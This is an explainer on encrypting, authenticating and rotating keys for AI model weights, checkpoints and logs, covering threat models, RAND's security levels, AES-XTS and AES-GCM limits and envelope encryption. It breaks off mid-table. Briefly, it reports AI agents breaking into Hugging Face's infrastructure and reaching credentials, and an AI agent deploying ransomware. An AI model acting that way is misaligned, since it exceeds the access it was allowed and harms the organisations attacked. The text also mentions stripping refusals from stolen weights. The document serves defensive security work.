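# Encryption, integrity checks and rotation policy for model weights, checkpoints and logs

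## What is protected, against whom, and with which tools

A trained AI model is a set of computer files made up almost entirely of weights, the numbers the model learns in training. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan for combining them, are enough to run the model. Anyone who can read the files can copy them in minutes, anyone who can write to them can alter them without visible sign, and a failed disk or a careless command can destroy them. Developers protect the files with old techniques (encryption, digital fingerprints, signatures and backups), but the files are unusually large and expensive to make, and a working AI service must be able to read them on many machines at all hours.

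Weights deserve protection first, according to a study of weight security by RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, because they incorporate the training data, computing power and algorithmic improvements that went into the model. A thief who has the weights needs none of these. The thief would still need the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

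### What the files contain and where copies arise

A training run can last for months on thousands of chips, and some of those chips will fail. The training software therefore saves checkpoints at intervals so that the run can restart from the latest one. Each checkpoint holds the weights at that moment and usually the optimizer state, which consists of running statistics that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight. A thief who takes a checkpoint containing both can run the model and continue training it from that point.

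Developers usually train a large model in two phases, a long one on a large amount of text and a shorter one that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A checkpoint saved between the two has most of the knowledge and few or none of the refusals, which can make it worse to lose than the released model, even though it is clumsier to use. People with full access to a model's weights have repeatedly removed its refusals with a modest amount of further training, so the earlier checkpoint saves a skilled thief only some time, but it may help an unskilled one much more. Staff may also guard an intermediate checkpoint less carefully because they don't think of it as the product. A thief who takes either model also avoids the filters and monitoring that the developer runs around its public service.

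Logs are time-ordered records of events. Some record the training run itself (error rates, hardware faults), some record who opened which weights, and some record what a deployed model received and did. They provide evidence after an incident, but attackers have also used them. In October 2026 an intruder used an access key that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. Fireworks had exposed the key. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, it opened a storage area with session traces of coding agents, mostly from 2025. Some traces contained unredacted credentials, which gave access to Cursor's business software and to further credentials there. On October 29 the intruder used a stolen internal credential to plant a doctored copy of Anthropic's Claude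 Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, exposing up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. The credentials in the traces concerned fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers.

Routine work produces many copies of a model's weights. The training cluster writes checkpoints to its own storage, a backup system copies them elsewhere, and evaluation teams load them on test servers. Once the model is in service, every group of inference servers (the machines that run the model for users) holds a full set of weights, often in several data centres and sometimes in another company's cloud. Researchers may pull a copy to a workstation, and some customers run the model on their own premises. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as an attack method, because an intruder can choose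 a less guarded copy. It also notes that most work with weights does not require free read access to the whole file, so a developer can instead give staff an interface to the model that resists copying.

### An example run

The later arithmetic on keys, hashes and storage uses an invented model with 400 billion parameters (a parameter is one learned number), trained for 90 days. The model computes with 2-byte weights, which take up 800 gigabytes. During training, the software also keeps a full-precision, 4-byte copy of each weight, because rounding to 2 bytes would erase many small updates. The optimizer stores two more 4-byte numbers per weight: a running average of its recent gradients, which indicate how to adjust it, and a running average of their squares.

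| Part of a checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as the model uses them | 2 | 0.8 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 1.6 TB |
| Two optimizer averages | 8 | 3.2 TB |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 5.6 TB |

Saving every 30 minutes produces 48 checkpoints a day and 4,320 over the run, each of which someone could steal. Keeping them all would take about 24.2 petabytes, some 30,000 times the size of the final deployed weights.

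The size of model weights gives the defender time, provided that somebody monitors or limits outgoing traffic. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls weights uniquely defensible because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, as an engineer can with an algorithm, and because moving them unnoticed is hard. But over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the example run's 800 gigabytes of weights could leave the building in under 11 minutes. A thief who holds the transfer to 1 megabyte per second to avoid notice needs a little over nine days for the weights and about 65 for a full checkpoint. Thieves can also shrink the file first. Rounding to 4 bits per weight, which usually reduces a model's quality only somewhat, cuts the 800 gigabytes to 200.

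### Theft, tampering, corruption and loss

These files face four threats that require different defences. Theft is unauthorised copying, which the owner may not notice because the original file is still there. Tampering is deliberate alteration. Accidental corruption is unintended alteration by a faulty disk, memory chip or program. Loss means that no usable copy remains. Protecting against one threat can worsen another. For example, extra backups make loss less likely but give a thief more places to look.

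The best-known theft of model weights followed Meta's release of its language model LLaMA in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them for public download. Meta could not get them back. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. RAND cites both episodes and concludes that a model at the frontier of its day has leaked irretrievably at least once, arguably twice. The Mistral leak, and very probably the LLaMA one, came from someone the developer had given access to, and encrypting the developer's own disks would not have stopped either leak.

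Among the latest confirmed cases, the breach at Fireworks comes closest to a theft of weights by outsiders. The company detected an intrusion on October 6, 2026, and its first bulletin reported no evidence of access to models, training data or queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). But on November 9, Fireworks said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the models more exactly as unfinished weights, which are much like checkpoints. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) also reports a second intrusion, in which attackers broke into an outside cloud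 provider on October 23 and moved from there to Fireworks' development machines the next day.

Fireworks has not said publicly whose models these were or how many, and "affected" does not necessarily mean that complete, usable files left its systems. The attackers seem to have wanted access tokens for AI services instead, which criminals resell while the victim pays the bill. But the month between the two bulletins shows that a company that logs its systems and hires outside investigators may still need weeks to learn that someone reached its weights.

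People can also misuse a model without holding its files. *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI* (Landymore) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group on Discord used a restricted preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The members guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had stored earlier models, and Bloomberg's source claimed to have permissions through contract work. Anthropic said it was investigating. Nothing in the account suggests that the weights left Anthropic's control. This matters because a developer can cut off access to its service but cannot stop an intruder from using a copy of the weights.

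No leading developer has publicly confirmed that an outsider broke in and stole the weights of a flagship model it meant to keep closed. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-term intrusions of this type run for years before discovery. Companies also have reasons not to disclose breaches. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. It adds that most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents at the time of writing.

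Tampering is better documented publicly, mostly through cases from open repositories, where anyone can upload a model. In the spring of 2026, unknown attackers copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a freely downloadable model, almost word for word on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and added a loading script that installed password-stealing software. The fake repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a suspicion that the attackers inflated the download count.

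HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行* describes a subtler case from November. A security researcher, Düzgün, scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five models advertised as uncensored. In two of them, the malicious code was initially inactive, stored after the end of the model's data. At least ten days later, the uploader changed the chat template, text in the file's header that formats conversations, so that certain applications ran the code when they loaded the model. A user who had examined the first version and then trusted later versions by name would have missed the change. Openly published weights therefore need protection against tampering, even though theft is not a concern.

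Model weights can be corrupted without an attacker. In a common 2-byte number format (bfloat16), flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes its value by less than one percent, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.01 into a number with 37 digits. Neither flip changes the file's name or size. Some errors crash a run immediately, and others have no measurable effect. Errors between these extremes are troublesome because later checkpoints inherit the damage.

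Model files can be lost by accident or through extortion. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) that looks for about 180 file types, including model checkpoints, training datasets and vector databases. An AI agent deployed it, succeeding on the second attempt. *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Sysdig's estimate that rebuilding a model costs $75,000 to $500,000. This vendor estimate would be far too low for a run the size of the example. Sysdig's advice to keep offline snapshots of production models applies whatever the cost of rebuilding.

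### Attackers, and RAND's five security levels

RAND counts 38 distinct methods of attack on weights, in nine categories. Many are routine, such as exploiting unpatched software or tricking an employee out of a password. Others are specific to AI, and some are physical or involve people, such as an armed break-in, bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate. The vast majority have occurred in the real world. RAND interviewed 32 experts and, with their help, estimated which attackers could carry out each method. It judged eight methods probably infeasible for anyone below the level of a capable state organisation. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary digital attacks and how serious the insider threat is, but disagreed widely about physical intrusion, supply chains and side channels (reading secrets from a machine's power use or emissions).

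From these estimates RAND derived five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should withstand:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most professional attackers who look for easy targets and spend only moderate effort on any one of them.
- SL3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and malicious insiders.
- SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state cyber organisations.
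- SL5 should plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each level also has a list of controls. RAND analyzes only the theft of models, not their integrity or availability, so a developer could in principle reach a high level and still lose its checkpoints to a fire or serve a corrupted file.

The scale dates from 2024, and the attackers have changed since. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), written for the security company Wiz, counts at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026. Wiz's later total was 14, according to Infobae. Wiz found no shared vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group. In the two thefts of customer keys that it traced, someone tested the stolen key within 30 minutes. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed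 saw breaches rise sharply that month. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, in The Business Times, links the surge to AI tools that carry out long operations almost unaided.

In a July 2026 notice, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its production infrastructure and reached internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own, working on a security evaluation. If software can cheaply do what used to take a skilled team, attacks that RAND assigned to its higher categories may come within reach of less capable attackers, and a security level that a developer reached in 2024 may offer less protection now.

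### The cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key both to scramble data and to restore it. It is fast enough for terabytes, so engineers use it to encrypt the weight files themselves, but everyone who must read the data needs the same key. Public-key encryption avoids this by using a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt. It is much slower, so engineers use it for small items, mainly to pass a symmetric key between parties who don't yet share a secret.

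Encryption alone hides data but does not always reveal changes to it. With some methods, an attacker who cannot read a file can still flip chosen bits in it, and the owner will decrypt the altered version without any warning. Authenticated encryption detects such changes. The software computes a short tag from the data and the key and stores it with the file. At decryption, it recomputes the tag and stops with an error if the two differ.

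A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used SHA-256 method reduces any file, even a 5.6-terabyte checkpoint, to 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is infeasible. Anyone can compute a hash without a secret, so if an intruder can replace both a file and its published hash, comparing the two will not reveal the change. A digital signature addresses this by requiring a private key. The signer uses the key to make a value from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature does not show whether the file was sound when the signer approved it.

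None of these tools prevents data loss. Encryption adds another way to lose data, because if the key to an encrypted checkpoint is lost, even its owner can't read it.

Engineers also distinguish between data stored on a disk, data moving across a network, and data in use in a processor. Encryption protects the first two well. Weights in use are normally unencrypted in memory because the chip has to compute with them, and protecting them there takes special hardware.

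"Rotation" has two meanings here. Key rotation replaces a cryptographic key with a new one, on a schedule or after a suspected leak, without deleting the data. Checkpoint rotation deletes older checkpoints according to a set rule as new ones are saved. If the example run kept only its ten latest checkpoints, it would need 56 terabytes of storage instead of 24.2 petabytes. Cryptographic erasure links the two, because a developer gets rid of an encrypted checkpoint by destroying every copy of its key.

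## Encrypting weights and checkpoints in storage and transfer

A checkpoint passes through several layers of software and hardware between the training program and the disk, and a developer can encrypt it at any of them. Anyone who can read the data before it reaches the layer that encrypts it gets the plaintext (the unencrypted data), so the choice of layer determines which attackers the encryption stops.

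### Four layers of encryption

A self-encrypting drive encrypts data in its own controller and decrypts it for whatever machine has unlocked the drive. With volume encryption, the server's operating system encrypts the data, so the drive or a storage system elsewhere on the network holds only ciphertext (encrypted data). A storage service, such as a cloud provider's file store, encrypts files as they arrive and decrypts them for each authorised request. At the application layer, the training program encrypts each checkpoint before writing it anywhere.

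| Layer | Thief with the disk | Storage administrator | Intruder with a valid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | Stopped, if the drive has lost power and locked | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Volume | Stopped, if the key is not on the same disk | Stopped, unless they also administer the server | Not stopped |
| Storage service | Stopped | Stopped only if they handle disks and cannot use the service's keys | Stopped only if the account may not use the key |
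| Application | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, unless the account can also obtain the key |

The intruder who reached Cursor's session traces had a working access key, and a storage service that manages its own encryption decrypts files for anyone with such a key. A developer can make this kind of access harder by keeping the encryption key in a separate key service and letting only a few accounts use it. An intruder then needs permission to use the encryption key as well as permission to read the files.

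Application-layer encryption stops more attackers than drive or volume encryption, but it protects only what the program deliberately encrypts. It misses temporary files and memory dumps, whereas drive or volume encryption covers everything written to the disk. Developers with valuable weights therefore have good reason to use both. No layer of encryption helps once an intruder controls a machine that is running the model, because the weights, and often the key, are in that machine's memory.

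RAND's list of controls for model weights calls for encryption in storage and in transit "to ensure confidentiality and integrity", but does not specify a method. The usual method of encrypting disks provides only confidentiality.

### AES-XTS for disks

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks with a secret key, usually of 128 or 256 bits. Data longer than one block needs a mode of operation, a rule for applying the cipher block by block. Most disk encryption, including BitLocker, VeraCrypt and many self-encrypting drives, uses the XTS mode, according to *XTS mode revisited* (Brož and Sedláček, 2025).

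XTS treats a disk as a series of numbered sectors, usually of 4,096 bytes. It encrypts the sector number with one key and derives from the result a different 16-byte mask for each block in the sector. With a second key, K, it then encrypts each block:

C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the data block, T is its mask, C is the ciphertext, and ⊕ flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1. The mask makes identical data in two places on the disk encrypt to different ciphertext.

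XTS was designed to encrypt data without making it longer, which leaves no room for an authentication tag, according to *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved the mode. If an attacker changes one bit of the ciphertext, the whole 16-byte block decrypts to random-looking bytes, and the system returns them without an error. In the example model, that block holds eight 2-byte weights. About half of all random bfloat16 values have a magnitude of 2 or more, while most trained weights are well below 1, so the damage can be serious even though the attacker cannot choose the new values. The attacker can also write back an older copy of a sector, which will decrypt correctly.

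XTS works well against someone who steals a drive and sees its ciphertext once. Brož and Sedláček point out that this threat model relies on owners noticing when a device leaves their control. The threat model fits cloud storage poorly because an attacker there may be able to read and modify an encrypted disk image many times. An attacker who compares two snapshots of the same disk can see which 16-byte blocks changed.

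Encrypting more data under one pair of XTS keys increases the chance that the data and mask of two blocks will combine to the same value. If that happens, an attacker who can overwrite one block can make the other decrypt to anything. By Brož and Sedláček's formula, the chance of such a match is about 2^-56 for 1 TiB of data and 2^-40, or one in a trillion, for 256 TiB. A draft of the revised IEEE standard set the maximum amount of data for a key pair within this range. Brož and Sedláček question the benefit of such a limit, since a thief with a stolen drive cannot use the attack and an attacker who keeps snapshots might succeed anyway.

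NIST appears to be making the limit official. Its *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announces a draft revision that adopts the finished 2025 IEEE standard and clarifies how much data a key may encrypt. At 256 TiB per key pair, one pair could encrypt the example run's ten latest checkpoints, while all 4,320 would need at least 86 pairs.

NIST also advises limiting encryption without authentication to applications that cannot tolerate the extra bytes of a tag. Checkpoint files have no such constraint.

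### AES-GCM and its limits

AES-GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a widely used form of authenticated encryption. For each message, the software chooses a nonce, a value normally 96 bits long that it must never reuse with the same key. It joins the nonce to a counter, encrypts the successive counter values with AES, and XORs the resulting stream of random-looking bytes with the data to produce the ciphertext. It also computes an authentication tag, usually 16 bytes long, over the ciphertext and any additional data that should be authenticated but not encrypted.

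*Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the GCM volume of the same NIST series, sets two limits that affect checkpoints. A single message can be at most 64 GiB minus 32 bytes, or about 69 GB. The example model's 800 GB of weights would therefore need at least 12 messages, and a full checkpoint at least 82. If the software picks its nonces at random, one key may encrypt no more than 2^32 messages, about 4.3 billion.

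The second limit exists because random nonces can repeat by chance. For q messages with 96-bit nonces, the probability of a repeat is roughly q²/2^97, or 2^-33 at the limit. One repeat probably lets an attacker work out the secret value used to compute the tags and forge new ones. An attacker who also knows a message's plaintext can then replace it with any other text of the same length. Günther warns in *AEAD Limits* (2026), a draft on the safe use of such ciphers, that repeating a nonce also seriously damages confidentiality.

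In practice, software encrypts a large file in chunks, each of which is a separate GCM message with its own nonce and tag. This lets a machine check and decrypt the part it needs without reading the whole file. With chunks of 1 MiB, the example run uses up its allowance as follows:

- A 5.6 TB checkpoint contains about 5.34 million chunks.
- At 48 saves a day, the software encrypts about 256 million chunks daily.
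- A single key for the whole run reaches 2^32 messages after 16.75 days, on day 17, during the 805th save.
- Over 90 days, that key would encrypt about 23 billion messages, more than five times the limit.

Encrypting each checkpoint with a new key keeps every key at 0.12% of the limit. The nonces and tags add about 150 megabytes per checkpoint, which is negligible.

Even after 90 days on a single key, the chance of a repeated nonce would be about one in 300 million, so nothing would suddenly break on day 17. But sharing the key among several runs increases the risk. Giving each checkpoint its own key is easy and also lets the developer cryptographically erase checkpoints one at a time.

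Larger chunks would also help. With 64 MiB chunks, a single key would last almost three years, although a reader would have to receive 64 times as much data before it could check a chunk. Another option is to build each 96-bit nonce from a device identifier and a counter. Dworkin exempts this method from the 2^32 limit and suggests 32 bits for the identifier and 64 for the counter. The danger is that if training software restarts from an old checkpoint and restores the old nonce counter with it, it will encrypt new data with nonces it has already used. Dworkin requires protection against this after a power failure, for example by keeping the stored counter ahead of the one in use.

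NIST is revising its 2007 rules for GCM. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops described the 2^32 limit as a significant problem. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM with 192-bit nonces. With 2^64 random nonces, the probability of a repeat would be about 2^-64. The revision will also remove tags shorter than 96 bits from ordinary GCM. NIST had no draft text when it issued the second call in June 2026, so developers still have to work within the old limits. Some designs support longer nonces on existing AES hardware. For example, *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)* (Gueron, 2025) describes a design that combines a 32-byte root key with 24-byte random nonces.

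### Binding chunks to their place and version

A valid tag shows that someone with the key encrypted a chunk, but not that the chunk is in the right place. If an attacker with write access to the storage swaps two chunks of a weight file along with their nonces and tags, both chunks still pass the check, and the model loads with two blocks of 524,288 weights each in the wrong position.

To prevent this, the writer includes the chunk's position and origin in the additional data that the tag covers. The reader independently works out what these values should be and supplies them at decryption, which fails if they don't match the writer's.

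| Attack | Value that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Swapping or repeating chunks within a file | Chunk number |
| Inserting a chunk from another model or file | Model and file identifiers |
| Inserting a chunk from an older checkpoint | Training step and a unique identifier for the save |
| Removing chunks from the end | Total number of chunks, or a mark on the last one |

The reader must take these values from its own request, because an attacker who moves a chunk can move its stored label too. It should also wait for the last chunk before treating the file as complete. Software that uses each chunk as it arrives may act on half a file before detecting that the rest is missing.

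These checks do not detect an attacker who replaces an entire checkpoint and its identifiers with an older set. Dworkin notes that GCM does not by itself prevent someone from replaying an old message. The machine that loads the checkpoint needs a trusted record, stored elsewhere, of which save to expect. A separate key for each checkpoint helps if the machine requests the key for the expected save, because older files will then fail to decrypt.

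### Sharded saves, background saves and speed

Large training runs split a checkpoint into shards, which many machines write at the same time. If 1,000 machines shared the example checkpoint equally, each would write 5.6 gigabytes, or about 5,340 chunks. They could all use the checkpoint's key with random nonces and stay far below the limit. Counter nonces would also work, but only if no two machines ever had the same identifier, and cloned virtual machines or replacements for failed servers can easily reuse an identifier. Deriving a separate key for each shard in each save attempt removes the dependence on machine identifiers.

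AES-GCM-SIV, a variant of GCM, reduces the damage from a repeated nonce. The Internet Research Task Force suggests considering it wherever software cannot guarantee unique nonces, such as when several machines encrypt with the same key. AES-GCM-SIV encrypts at about two-thirds of GCM's speed because it processes the data twice, but its decryption speed is within 5% of GCM's for messages of several kilobytes or more.

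Many training programs save checkpoints in the background. They copy the weights and optimizer state to ordinary memory, then encrypt and upload the copy while training continues. This shortens the pause in training but leaves a second plaintext copy in memory, or on a local disk if memory runs out. The copy must also not change until the save ends, because a program that retries a failed upload might otherwise encrypt different data with the same nonces.

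A crash during a sharded save can leave new shards next to old ones. The save identifier in each chunk's additional data prevents a reader from mixing them. The program should write a completion record after the last shard arrives, and readers should ignore any checkpoint without one.

Encryption rarely limits how fast a checkpoint can be saved. Recent server processors have built-in AES instructions that let one core encrypt several gigabytes per second. At an assumed 4 gigabytes per second, a single core would need over 23 minutes to encrypt the full checkpoint, which is most of the half hour between saves. Splitting the work across 1,000 machines, using one core on each, reduces the time to 1.4 seconds, or about 2.1 seconds with AES-GCM-SIV. If the shared storage accepts 100 gigabytes per second, writing the checkpoint takes 56 seconds, and 25 cores in total can encrypt fast enough to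 keep up.

Engineers should measure these rates on their own machines. OpenSSL and Cryptsetup include benchmarks that encrypt data in memory, and engineers can compare the results with the write speed of their storage. An actual save that is much slower than the benchmark often indicates that the program encrypts on one core or copies the data too many times.

### Transfer between sites

Decrypting a disk's files and sending them over an unprotected connection would expose them in transit. Sending raw XTS-encrypted sectors is a poor substitute for a protected connection because the recipient cannot detect changes, and Dworkin notes that the mode's designers did not intend it for data in transit.

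TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, usually protects weights and checkpoints in transfer. It authenticates the server, and optionally the client, and encrypts the traffic with a mode such as AES-GCM. But a TLS connection often ends at a proxy at the edge of a data centre, and the data may continue from there in plaintext. If the training program has already encrypted the checkpoint, the proxy and every machine behind it handle only ciphertext. Outsiders can still see when a transfer takes place and roughly how large it is.

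*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for RAND's highest security level, requires much more. All network traffic between facilities must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Each device must be validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. The most closely guarded areas, where machines have direct access to weights, may not have direct network links to each other. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave these areas, and transfers above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

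A courier who delivers one full checkpoint on a drive in 12 hours moves data at an average of about 1 gigabit per second. That is enough for backups and for delivering a finished model, but a training run spread over several sites normally exchanges updates far more often than that. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may make such training infeasible. They also list as an open question whether even several encryption devices can secure a long-distance link against a state.

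For a shipment, the program should encrypt the files before writing them to the drive, and the key should travel by another route. The drive's own encryption serves as a second layer. The sender should keep the original until the recipient has checked every authentication tag, in case the drive is damaged or lost. Tape can also store the tags. An IEEE standard (2019) specifies authenticated encryption, including GCM, for tape drives and other devices that can store slightly more than the original data.

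### Ciphertext that an attacker keeps for a quantum computer

An attacker can copy ciphertext now and wait for a quantum computer that can break the encryption. AES-256 should withstand this. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum attack known, would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, but most of those steps would have to run one after another, and nobody has a realistic prospect of building a machine that could finish them.

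The public-key methods in general use, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are much weaker against quantum attack. A sufficiently large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could recover their private keys. Older TLS connections use these methods to agree on the AES key for the session, so someone who recorded the whole connection could later recover that key and read everything sent. Stored files have the same weakness if the developer encrypts the data key with RSA and keeps the result beside the checkpoint, because an attacker who broke RSA could recover the data key without attacking AES.

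NIST standardised a replacement, ML-KEM, in 2024, and recent TLS software can combine it with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both. Developers can also protect data keys with AES-256 instead of a public key. Neither change protects ciphertext that an attacker has already copied.

This matters more the longer the contents stay valuable or sensitive. Newer models overtake old ones so quickly that today's weights will probably have little commercial value by the time such a computer exists. Users' conversations, personal information in training data, and checkpoints with dangerous knowledge could remain sensitive for much longer, so the connections and wrapping methods that protect them should be updated first.

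### Finding plaintext that encryption missed

The most common failures involve data that was never encrypted. When an inference server crashes, the operating system may write the server's memory to disk, which can include all the weights on that machine. The operating system may also move parts of memory to a swap file. Download tools keep local copies of models to avoid fetching them again, and conversion scripts leave temporary files behind. Interrupted uploads and old disk snapshots can preserve plaintext that staff believe they have deleted.

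An AI data centre typically combines local disks with block, file and object storage, and its accelerators cache model parameters in their own memory (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*). A list of official checkpoint folders therefore covers only a small part of the places to search for weights and checkpoints.

Engineers can check for unencrypted copies of weights by using a small test model whose weights contain a distinctive sequence of numbers. They save the model, interrupt an upload, crash the program and restore a backup, then search every disk, storage account and memory dump for the sequence. Because software may convert weights between formats, they should look for both the 2-byte and the 4-byte versions. They should search from inside the running system, where an intruder could read these files even if drive encryption hides them from someone reading the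 raw disks.

A rougher test for real files is to compress them. Properly encrypted data does not shrink, but bfloat16 weights often lose a quarter or more of their size because their exponents fall in a narrow range. If a supposedly encrypted checkpoint shrinks noticeably, it probably contains plaintext. A checkpoint that does not shrink may still be unencrypted, because it may already have been compressed.

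Some encryption errors leave every file looking properly encrypted. Scanning the stored nonces will reveal any that repeat under the same key, and for one example checkpoint this means reading only about 64 megabytes. Engineers should also alter, swap and remove chunks in a test copy and confirm that loading fails each time, because programs sometimes log a failed tag check as a warning and use the data anyway.

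To prevent leaks, developers can turn off memory dumps on machines that hold weights, or send the dumps to encrypted storage with the same access rules as the model. The server can encrypt swap and temporary files with a random volume key that it creates at each start and keeps only in memory, so the files become unreadable when the machine loses power.

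## Keeping, rotating and destroying encryption keys

If each checkpoint has its own data key (the key that encrypts the file), the example run produces 4,320 data keys. At 32 bytes each, they total about 138 kilobytes, which a thief can move far more easily than terabytes of weights. Developers therefore encrypt the data keys too, using a wrapping key that they guard much more closely.

### Envelope encryption

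This arrangement is called envelope encryption. The wrapping key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without letting them out, or in a cloud provider's key service, which usually runs on such devices. Saving a checkpoint takes five steps:

1. The training program asks the key service for a new data key and supplies the checkpoint's identifier.
2. The service generates a random data key, encrypts a copy of it with the wrapping key, and returns both the plaintext key and the wrapped copy.
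3. The program encrypts the checkpoint with the plaintext key.
4. It stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted file.
5. It erases the plaintext key from memory.

To load the checkpoint, a program sends the wrapped key back to the service. The service checks that the program has permission, records the request, unwraps the key and returns it. The HSM handles only a few dozen bytes per checkpoint, because most HSMs would take far too long to encrypt 5.6 terabytes. The wrapping should authenticate the checkpoint's identifier. Otherwise, a program with permission to open one checkpoint could get another checkpoint's key unwrapped by submitting it under the permitted identifier.

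*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and allied agencies, recommends encrypting weights, outputs and logs in storage and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM makes the wrapping key, which encrypts the data keys, very hard to copy. But an intruder with permission to use the wrapping key can use the HSM to unwrap one data key after another.

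### Who may unwrap keys

Most of the accounts that handle checkpoints never need to unwrap a key. A backup system, for example, can copy encrypted files and their wrapped keys without being able to read either. The example developer could divide permissions like this:

| Account | Create data keys | Unwrap data keys | Read encrypted files | Change key permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | Yes | Current run only | Yes | No |
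| Inference servers | No | Released model only | Yes | No |
| Backup system | No | No | Yes | No |
| Storage administrator | No | No | Yes | No |
| Key administrator | No | No | No | With a second person's approval |

RAND's baseline controls for AI systems include role-based access, with each user given only the permissions they need. Giving the released model its own wrapping key makes this simpler, because key services usually attach permissions to wrapping keys. A key service can also require proof of which software a machine is running before releasing a data key.

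When storage and keys have separate administrators, neither administrator can read the weights alone. The storage administrator cannot unwrap the keys, and the key administrator cannot reach the files. The separation fails if one person can take on both roles, as the owner of a cloud account often can. A key administrator who can edit permissions could also grant themselves the right to unwrap keys, so the policy in the table requires a second approval.

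Legitimate unwrapping is rare enough to monitor closely. The example run creates 48 data keys a day but needs to unwrap one only when it restarts or someone evaluates a saved checkpoint. An account that unwraps the keys of 200 old checkpoints in an hour should trigger an alarm.

### Dual approval and split keys

With dual approval, the key service carries out a request only after two authorised people approve it. This suits rare and dangerous operations, such as changing permissions, deleting the wrapping key or exporting a backup of it. It would be impractical for saves that happen every half hour, day and night. An intruder who controls the software that enforces the rule, or both approvers' accounts, can get around it.

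Splitting a key among several people removes this dependence on software. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, turns a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can restore it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For a 3-of-5 split of a secret number s, a program picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives holder number x this share:

f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod 17)

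"Mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. With s = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, holders 1 to 5 receive the shares 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can calculate the secret, f(0) = s. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because for each of the 17 possible secrets exactly one curve fits both of their shares. Real systems replace 17 with a prime larger than any 256-bit key.

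A 3-of-5 split survives the loss of two shares and the theft of two others. If each holder is independently unreachable one day in ten, fewer than three will be available on about 0.9% of days. Holders who work in the same building are not independent, so the developer should spread the shares over several sites. The holders should also combine their shares inside an HSM, because an ordinary laptop would end up with the whole key. Gathering and combining shares is too slow for daily work, so developers mostly use split keys to protect a backup of the wrapping key.

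### Three operations called rotation

People use "key rotation" for three operations with very different costs:

| Operation | What changes | Work for all 4,320 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
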